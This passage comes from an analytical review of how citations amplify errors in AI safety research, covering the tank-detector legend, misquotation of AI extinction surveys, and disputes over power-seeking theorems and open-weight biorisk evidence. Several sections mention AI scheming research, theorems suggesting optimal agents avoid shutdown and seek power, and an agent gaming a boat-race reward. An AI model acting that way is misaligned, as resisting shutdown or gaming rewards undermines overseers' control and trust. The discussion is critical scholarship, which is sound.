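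The rest of Navaie's work is still at the planning stage. Navaie has registered a study of at least 30 randomly chosen papers, with two coders, and proposes a four-stage programme to validate the scoring. One stage would test whether papers that follow the code replicate more often. Until that work is done, Navaie's figures give reason to suspect that outside checks are rare, but are a poor basis for estimating how rare.

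### Few groups and shared funders

Even in a large field, only a few groups may work on a particular claim. If they train together, use the same methods and review one another's drafts, their papers may share mistakes, much like papers from a single laboratory.

The best available evidence about the AI safety field is journalism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes researchers who reviewed work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They wrote that most of the papers claiming to find it came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon. They feared repeating the mistake of 1970s researchers who hoped to teach apes language and read too much into the animals' behaviour. Their account makes bias plausible, but it does not include a count of independent groups, and people who expect a danger may simply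 be the first to look for it.

The organisations that test AI models also have close ties to their developers. According to Transformer, several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, came from leading AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Such ties give evaluators expertise that outsiders lack, but also make them more likely to share the developers' assumptions.

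Funding is concentrated as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer reports that a small number of donors with similar views also fund many of the programmes that train new researchers. One of these programmes, MATS, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier.

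A funder can create shared blind spots without interfering in any study. If it thinks a question is settled, the people it supports may never test that question again, much as the doctors in Zollman's simulations stopped collecting data on a treatment they had abandoned. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. He called the recent surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

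Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it has paid for public criticism of a field it supports. A better test would compare findings on the same question from researchers who share a funder and researchers who don't. If the two groups agreed, shared funding would be much less worrying.

### Closed models and company approval

Outsiders can rarely repeat an experiment on a model that only its developer can use. They may not have access to the training data, the full test results or the exact version of the model. An error can then survive because even sceptical outsiders cannot check for it.

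Both red-teaming papers in Navaie's audit scored 0 for transparency. One was OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which many later papers had to rely on to discuss that model. A company may have good reasons to withhold details, such as preventing misuse, but withholding them still makes its claims harder to check.

Companies can also control which results appear. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and the possibility of refusal discouraged people from starting some projects. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. This resembles the publication bias that Nissen and colleagues modelled, although Transformer's evidence comes from anonymous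 accounts of a single company.

Company approval of publications would tend to hide evidence of danger, whereas a community that already fears rogue AI may exaggerate it. A synthesis of papers on one risk could therefore be too alarming or too reassuring, depending on who wrote the most cited papers. The field's structure gives reasons to expect errors, but it doesn't show whether error and citations are positively or negatively correlated.

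### Citations that come before review

Conferences are slow by the standards of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world" for people who study the newest models. Researchers therefore read and cite preprints. For example, other teams built on the preprint about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, for months before *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025.

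If reviewers find a mistake during those months, the citing papers may already have repeated it. The authors can correct the preprint, but people who cited the old version don't have to correct their own work.

Peer review would not have stopped every such error, since half of the reviewed papers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample failed to replicate. In a minor example, the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper attributes more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics to 5% of papers, whereas the results section gives the corresponding figure for 5% of authors. The abstract's wording appeared in the preprint and remains in the version a conference published in 2026. Anyone who cites the abstract without reading the results will probably repeat the error.

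### Deference to senior figures

Some questions in AI safety have so little direct evidence that people rely on the judgement of those who have thought about them longest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote many of the early arguments about AI risk. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* accepts this as a reason to give his views weight, but argues that his history of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at least cancels it out. It concludes that his estimates should count no more than those of other established researchers.

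*The problem of graceful deference* argues that because so many people in the AI safety community deferred to the same person, the community put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build human-level AI. The strategy may still have been right, but if hundreds of people took it from one source, their agreement is weak evidence for it.

Deference can help each person and still harm the group. Suppose ten forecasters and one senior figure study a question separately, and each estimate has an independent error with variance σ². Each forecaster then publishes the average of their own estimate and the senior figure's. Every published forecast has variance σ²/2, so all ten people have become more accurate. But half of the senior figure's error is now in every forecast, and averaging the forecasts can't remove it. Their mean has variance

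σ²/4 + σ²/40 = 0.275σ²

compared with 0.1σ² if nobody had deferred. A reader who knew how the forecasters had made their estimates could double each forecast, subtract the senior figure's estimate and recover all ten original judgements.

This is a good argument for following *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, which asks people without their own views on when AI will reach some advanced level to name whoever they are relying on. The post also invited readers to take a survey, which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered in October 2022.

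Respondents most often said they relied on themselves or on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky had highly correlated views and grouped them under Open Philanthropy's name. Someone who consulted all three might therefore have learned little more than by consulting one. But the respondents were volunteers, and some may have exaggerated their independence, which carries prestige on these forums.

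### Criticism in public

Someone who wrote a newsletter about alignment papers once asked forum readers whether it might cause information cascades. One reader thought the risk was very low, because the newsletter kept its opinions separate from the papers' findings and the community was unusually alert to cascades. The writer replied that journalists also separate the two, yet readers often accept their opinions uncritically. As a remedy, the reader suggested that a second person publish a different opinion of the same paper.

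Some people change how they report their beliefs for this reason. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay about planning under uncertainty, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. They said this was close to their personal view, with little adjustment for other experts' opinions, "to avoid deference cascades". They added that their personal view was hard to separate from those opinions because talking to other people had shaped it.

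Transformer reports that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have detailed, good-faith discussions with quick replies, of a kind rare in traditional venues. A reader can point out a flaw within hours, and anyone who opens the post can see the objection below it. A conference paper usually has no comment section, so its readers must find any criticism themselves.

These debates aren't open to everyone. To join the Alignment Forum, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Authors on LessWrong can also ban people from commenting on their posts. The writer of *The problem of graceful deference* banned a critic who seemed to have misread the post. Other users publicly questioned the ban, and the writer later withdrew the reason given for it. Outsiders might also choose not to take part. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of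 Montreal, has warned that some established academics see LessWrong's users as confident and ignorant.

Shared code gives people another way to find mistakes. Roytburg and Miller, for example, released their code and filtered data, but only one of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot met the standard for transparency. Criticism and code will help most with experiments on models that anyone can run, and least with company reports on closed models or forecasts that nobody can test yet.

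### What nobody has measured

A 2026 search for studies of citation networks in AI safety found none that traced a single claim, as Greenberg did for β amyloid, though one search could have missed such a study. None of the studies of AI safety research described here measures quotation accuracy, so we have no figure for how often AI safety papers misdescribe their sources. Error rates from medicine are an uncertain guide because they vary so much between studies.

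Without these measurements, the argument that citations amplify errors in AI safety has to rely on individual cases and evidence from other fields. The features of AI safety make amplification plausible, but they don't show that it happens more than in medicine, or even that it happens often.

Researchers could build a citation network like Greenberg's for a specific AI safety claim, but it would take a lot of work. They would also have to read forum posts and company reports, because a network of only indexed papers could make a claim look unsupported when its evidence was in a post.

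## Two claims that changed in retelling: the tank detector and the survey of AI researchers

People have gone back to the sources of two well-known claims in AI safety: the story of a neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, and the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Case histories like these can show that a distortion happens and how it works, but not how often it happens, because people mostly check claims they already doubt.

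### The network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The researchers train the network on half of their pictures, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tests the network on new pictures, it does no better than chance. Somebody eventually notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones.

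Teachers use the tank detector story to warn about dataset bias, in which a system relies on a pattern created by accident when people collected its data. The story also suits AI safety writers because the network passes its makers' tests despite having learned the wrong thing.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern reports that several people searched for an original source for more than five years and found only secondary sources citing each other. Versions of the story differ in almost every detail. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some, the detector responds to clouds, shadows or the time of day. In one that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, it responds to a difference in how two rolls of film developed. In another, from a 2002 lecture at Rice University, robot tanks did nothing in sunshine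 and fired wildly under cloud.

The earliest printed version Gwern found dates from 1992, when the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus published it twice. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the two texts differ. An article Dreyfus wrote with Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus's book told it in nearly the same words but left out "the legend of", which is an example of citation transmutation.

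Later authors claimed more. A computing textbook said that the US military had carried out exactly this project, and a 1994 chemistry tutorial credited a BBC television programme. Dreyfus's book does tell the story, so a reference to it isn't quite a dead-end citation, but the book gives no evidence for the story. Each retelling therefore made the story look better supported without adding any data.

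### A question from the 1960s

Gwern traces the story to a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper on the method mentions no failure.

The story of the supposed failure probably began with a remark from the audience at a talk. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where somebody described a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anybody had confirmed this. Gwern proposes that people repeated the suggestion until it became a finding, then invented the failed Pentagon test to explain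 how the Army discovered the mistake. Nobody published a rebuttal because the Army had classified the results.

There is also a technical reason to doubt that Kanal's system made this mistake. A 1962 report from the project describes processing the pictures with a Laplacian, which responds to edges. In its simplest form, the Laplacian adds the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, b, the result changes by 4b − 4b = 0, so brightening a picture uniformly doesn't change the classifier's input.

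Parts of this history are still guesswork. Fredkin was recalling a meeting from half a century before, and the link between his remark and Kanal's project is only Gwern's inference. A secret failure could also have left no public record. The evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion than Gwern's, that the incident "probably never happened."

Yudkowsky helped spread the story in AI safety, but when he told it in 2008, he warned that he had never found an original source and that the parable "might or might not be fact". His chapters for two academic books contain similar passages.

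### Better examples of the same danger

Image classifiers can fail in the way the tank story describes. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, once had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and his classifier learned to recognise the bubbles instead of the insects. In a competition to identify fish from photographs, the species could be predicted from the boat, and models that relied on the boat failed on new pictures.

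A popular replacement for the tank story, about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by looking for snow, has also changed in retelling. A 2017 article presented the flaw as an accident, but Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether people would notice. This is citation diversion, since the article changed what its source reported.

Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates how much damage dataset bias usually does. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, a car detector's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they tried it on another collection of photographs. The loss was serious, but the detector still did better than guessing. Gwern considers badly chosen goals a greater danger, citing an agent that earned points in a boat-racing game by circling to hit targets instead of finishing the race.

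Weighting by citations could not have corrected the tank story. If a synthesis counted only primary evidence, it would have little more than Kanal and Randall's paper, and reweighting a single paper doesn't change the result. If it also counted retellings, weighting would favour books and textbooks over the web pages where Gwern and Kaufman questioned those retellings, because citation indexes mostly miss such pages. The choice of weights matters much less for the broader claim that networks can learn accidental features, because documented cases support it.

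### What the 2022 survey asked

The claim about AI researchers began with real data. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, reports in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

The survey asked every respondent to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for this outcome was 5%, meaning that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. A quarter gave 0%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%.

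AI Impacts worried that "extremely bad" was vague, so it also asked randomly chosen respondents one of two new questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% among the 149 people who answered the question about "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10% among the 162 who answered the one about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

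These medians look contradictory, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. But different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that opinion was divided close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so two groups that hardly differ can have medians of 5% and 10% if 49% of one and 51% of the other answer 10% or more.

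### How half the respondents became half the field

The most quoted version used the higher median. Mathias Sundin collected several examples in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), written for Warp News. The technology critic Tristan Harris wrote on his website that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction "from their inability to control AI". His version kept the cause but left out disempowerment, and it attributed the view of half of 162 respondents to half of all AI researchers.

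In *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark also left out that the question was about loss of control. His readers could easily have taken the figure for an answer to the broader question, where the median was 5%. The historian Yuval Noah Harari referred in *The New York Times* to "over 700 top academics", although 738 counts everyone who answered any part of the survey. All three are cases of citation diversion.

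AI Impacts, which ran the survey, made one of these changes in its own first summary, and authors who repeated the change were following that summary. It called the two medians "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%" and described the 5% as the chance of human extinction, without mentioning disempowerment.

Retellings changed the wording more than the number. Of the 559 people who answered the general question, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so "about half of those who answered" would have been accurate. The misleading part was the claim that they all meant extinction.

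Some writers misunderstood the median as well. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% does not mean about 5% of researchers expect disaster.

### The 4% response rate

Sundin wanted to correct the record but added an error of his own. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported that the question had "a response rate of four percent". The next day Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, recommended the article online as "worth reading".

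AI Impacts never showed the question to most respondents, so they had not skipped it. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that assigning questions at random let the team ask more of them without making the survey longer. The people who receive a question are a random sample of all the respondents. A low response rate is a problem because people who refuse may hold different opinions from those who answer, but random assignment does not create that problem.

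The small number of answers makes the estimate less precise. By Sundin's count, 81 of the 162 respondents gave 10% or more, and the 95% margin of error on that 50% is about 8 percentage points. Citing the 4% figure is also a citation diversion, because it presents a result of the survey's design as a refusal to answer.

Grace's defence works less well for people who gave up partway through the survey. She points out that 95% of respondents finished it in 2023, but in 2022 only 536 of the 738 did (73%). Counting only those who finished, the 2022 response rate was about 13%. If everyone who did not answer the general question would have put the risk below 10%, the share at 10% or more would fall from 48% to 36%. That is a large drop, but it is the most the missing answers could cause.

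Sundin's other complaints are stronger. The survey sampled authors at two conferences, who do not represent all AI researchers. People who quoted the survey chose the question with the highest median and left out the survey's optimistic answers. On the general question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one.

### A larger survey and its critics

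AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, contacting about 20,000 authors who had published in six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The table compares the answers from both years.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
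|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The larger sample gave the same medians, so the 2022 medians were not due to the small sample. But the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

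Even this paper words the result inconsistently. Its abstract says that up to 51% gave "at least" a 10% chance, while a later passage says "greater than" 10%. The later wording must be wrong for the question about control, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Dietterich, whose classifier had learned to recognise bubbles, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, and he doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey had left out the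 main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to the group's funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

The results could be too pessimistic if people like Dietterich declined to take the survey. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying participants and describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. Its best evidence against the bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure.

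A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, put a similar question to people who attended an event at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The paper also quotes the 2023 survey accurately, giving its wording, median, mean and number of answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, reports a "mean 14.4% extinction risk" within 100 years. It leaves out disempowerment and the median of 5%, and cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI instead of the survey.

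Nobody knows how to forecast AI risk well. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. The surveys are therefore a much better measure of AI researchers' stated views than of the danger itself.

### The opposite headline

Retellings can also make researchers sound less worried than they are. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Three per cent named existential risk. Intelligibberish reported this under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), as if the figure included everyone who worried about it at all. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK answered, "Our survey suggests not".

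But a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how many have a lesser one. Only 8.8% named misinformation, for example, while in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The headline is therefore another citation diversion. According to Grace, the London survey did have a response rate of 4%.

Readers sometimes get such errors fixed at the source. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. But the question was what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute changed its report after readers objected.

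### What the surveys support now

In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who replied, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The median answer was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the fourth. AI Impacts now says it can't tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and warns that calling the whole figure a risk of extinction can mislead.

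These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human comparison. It put the same question to 241 AI models, but many of them may have been trained on the same published estimates, so their answers should not count as 241 independent opinions.

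Newer surveys of experts measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but its examples of catastrophe include a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far from extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a policy preference, which people can hold for many reasons. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but a prominent individual's estimate doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks.

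Whether weighting by citations helps here depends on whether the synthesis counts the survey or the articles that cite it. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of its 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. A reader who treated the ten as separate evidence would count one survey ten times. Giving the most prominent articles more weight would also favour Harari's "over 700 top academics" over the correct count.

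A synthesis of the surveys themselves would probably do better. AI Impacts' surveys attract unusual attention, and they are larger and more carefully designed than most. But weighting them heavily would leave little weight for lower estimates. A 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences found a median estimate of a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and a smaller 2022 study of AI experts found a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. Some of the gap comes from how the questions were worded, which readers can check only in the original surveys.

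## Three contested cases: power-seeking theorems, open-weight models and single neurons

Once people found the original wording of the survey of AI researchers, they could see how retellings had changed it. Such changes are harder to detect when experts disagree about what a source shows. AI safety researchers have disagreed in this way about theorems on power-seeking, about experiments on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons, and about whether single neurons in a network mix unrelated concepts.

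### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. In many arguments about AI risk, people infer from this that AI agents with very different goals will all seek such things, an idea called instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad restates their main theorems and asks how far these support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

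The theorems describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state. An optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward, where each step into the future shrinks a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × mean of [V*(s) − R(s)]

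R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. The mean covers all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the future rewards, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it must move to A or B and stay there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways, and we average over all six. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, so the formula gives its power as the mean reward for shutdown, which is 2. At the junction, the agent can pick the better of A and B, so its power is the mean of the larger reward, about 2.7.

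An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should shut down in the two orders that give shutdown the highest reward, and go to the junction in the other four. If the junction led to 99 places instead of two, the agent should avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of all those open to it in another, the agent has at least as much power in the first state under most ways of rearranging the rewards. If two actions lead to different groups of states, and no other action leads to either group, optimal policies also tend to choose the action that leads to more options. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

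The proofs cover optimal agents that can fully observe their environment. The paper warns that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But it conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". A writer who cites the paper for that claim is citing a conjecture, not one of the theorems the paper is famous for.

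### Careful and loose citations of the theorems

In a forum debate about the paper, one commenter advised people not to cite it as a work that "formally proves a core AI alignment argument". The commenter pointed to an influential critic of AI safety who thought an earlier version had formalised instrumental convergence. Turner agreed with the advice but thought it was no longer necessary, because the later version had so many caveats. Turner had also since discussed the newer results and their limits with that critic.

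The commenter then tested the theorems on a hypothetical car on a one-way street. The car can wait at each point or drive on, and the last point represents shutdown. Waiting keeps more options open, but under most reward functions the car should drive on, since the best place to stop is probably further ahead. Turner replied that the example doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions, because a car that waits can still reach everything ahead of it. Most optimal policies still stop before the last point. Turner accepted that the paper needed to explain the condition better.

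The commenter also argued that the theorems rarely apply when chance plays a part. In the paper's Pac-Man example, dying leaves the player in one final state for good. If a ghost moves at random, no living player can be certain of reaching any particular final state. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires the living player's futures to contain an exact copy of the dead player's.

A short citation can leave out these exceptions. In a follow-up paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) write in summary that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power. Their summary includes the assumptions of full observation and optimal behaviour but omits the condition that the one-way street violates.

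In one passage, Thorstad carefully cites Turner and colleagues for results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and specifies that these are not results about achieving power. In an earlier sentence, Thorstad cites them more loosely, alongside Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith, for the argument that AI agents will seek power, disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who read only that sentence could easily think that the theorems support the whole argument. All these sentences come from people who know the theorems well, so they are weak evidence of how often other writers misstate the theorems.

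### Thorstad's objections and Turner's second thoughts

The argument for catastrophe requires AI agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad objects that the theorems establish much less. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about others and the law. An agent can likewise find power useful without wanting to take it at any cost.

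Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if designers chose among them at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but we can't infer from this how a reasonably decent person would behave. To predict what an AI system will do, we need to know which goals its training is likely to produce.

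Thorstad uses a "Dreamland" example to question whether counting states is informative. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the example with A and B with ten harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Ten of the twelve final states are now in Dreamland, so most rearrangements favour going there. If a sensible agent would treat the ten states much like one, counting states is a poor way to predict whether it will avoid shutdown. If the agent would instead be drawn to Dreamland, engineers could easily make it harmless by adding such states.

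A defender of the theorems could answer that developers want AI systems to do useful work, and that rewards for useful work would keep an agent out of Dreamland. This is a fair reply to the idea of an easy fix. But it depends on the rewards developers would actually choose, so the defender would no longer be drawing conclusions from most possible rewards.

An older theorem has a similar weakness. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe and found that it would drain any region it did not value to benefit other regions. Thorstad points out that somebody has to set the value of the region where humans live. If designers set it high, the agent in the same model moves resources towards humans.

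Thorstad also doubts that simple models of reward-seeking can represent a system clever enough to overpower humanity. Turner came to a related view, later commenting that the 2021 paper relied heavily on the mistaken assumption that a trained agent aims for reward. Rewards shape what an agent learns during training, but the trained agent may pursue something else. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and has added disclaimers to the paper, but remains proud of it.

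Turner has more confidence in the 2022 follow-up, which no longer requires optimal behaviour or full observation. Its results apply to any decision-making process that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its goal or reward. Thorstad replies that extending these results to advanced trained systems is speculation, as Turner and Tadepalli themselves call it.

The proofs are still valid, and Thorstad disputes only the conclusions drawn from them. They show that, in certain simple environments, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for a wide range of rewards. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained AI systems resist shutdown. A synthesis on that question shouldn't give the 2021 paper extra weight for being highly cited, because its theorems are about optimal agents, not trained ones. It also shouldn't count the follow-up theorems as independent confirmation, because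 they build on the same framework.

### Following the citations about open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first. One reason it gave was that they might help people develop biological weapons.

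The blogger 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in that paper and reported the results in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn looked for evidence on whether chatbots give people information that they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and whether a lack of such information is what prevents attacks.

Most of the cited works had no data on either point. A statement from a biosecurity meeting mainly cited government documents. An overview of AI and biological misuse contained no experiments, and called it an open question how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching people about dangerous topics. The policy paper cited this overview for what future models "could" do, so it did not present a hypothesis as fact, but a reader might have expected the reference to contain data.

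Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's models by questioning them, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone could. It described this effect as probably small at the time but growing quickly. It did not publish the results behind its judgement, so outsiders could not check them.

The policy paper reported Anthropic's caution in one place, but elsewhere it said that testing had identified "significant potential for biosecurity risk", which sounds more alarming than a small effect that might grow. It also cited a newspaper article about testimony to the US Congress by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The testimony was based on the same research, so the two citations should count as one source.

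Only one of the cited works reported an experiment on the main question. In it, three groups of students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about biological threats. The chatbots gave them worrying information, but no group tried to find the same information with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether chatbots made it easier to find.

The policy paper cited this experiment twice. The meeting statement and the overview also cited it, so a reader following the references could reach the same uncontrolled experiment by three routes. The Center for AI Safety also used it in a survey of catastrophic risks. According to 1a3orn, a follow-up experiment with an open-weight model, run by some of the same researchers, also had no control group that used a search engine.

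This is amplification by citation on a small scale. The audit is good evidence that the policy paper's references contained little data, but weaker evidence about the whole field, because it covered one topic in one paper. 1a3orn chose the paper because several people who worked on AI policy had praised it, but readers pointed out that those people had co-written it.

### Replies to the audit

Defenders of the policy paper replied that it was about future models. The paper stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were too risky. It advised developers to assess each model and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. 1a3orn's summary of the paper as an argument for banning powerful open models was itself a distortion.

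1a3orn conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but argued that the policy paper made its factual claims about models that might be far in the future and then recommended action soon. The complaint is reasonable, although a government that waited for proof of danger might act too late. To act before it had proof, a government would need a forecast, and an experiment on today's chatbots supports a forecast only if somebody explains how their abilities are likely to change.

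One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature it cited and of how strongly it argued its case. The team behind the follow-up experiment had discussed adding a control group that used only a search engine, but decided against it. One author agreed that this control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without it the study could not show that current open models significantly increase the risk.

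The same author still thought that future open models would be dangerous, because a chatbot can be a cheap tutor as well as supply facts. 1a3orn answered that a tutor in ordinary biology would be nearly as useful to an attacker. If so, removing a model's safeguards would add little danger, and the main question would be whether AI tutors should teach biology at all.

Another reply was that researchers may have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. It came from an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that employed two of the student experiment's authors. The employee acknowledged that a researcher who misreads secret evidence will stay wrong because nobody else can correct the mistake. 1a3orn suggested that organisations in this position should pay trusted critics to examine their reasoning.

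Secrecy could make a concern look less well supported than it is. A reader who finds no published data can't tell whether good evidence is being kept secret or doesn't exist. Either way, further citations of the published papers are no reason for that reader to become more confident.

The audit may also have cited selectively. 1a3orn suspected that Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this work, had done so to support a conclusion it had already reached. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research, not mentioned in the audit, arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk.

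### What later tests of biological risk found

The non-profit Active Site has since made the missing comparison in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described in early 2026. Some could use a leading language model from mid-2025, while the others had the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core laboratory tasks, and the model gave no significant advantage. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

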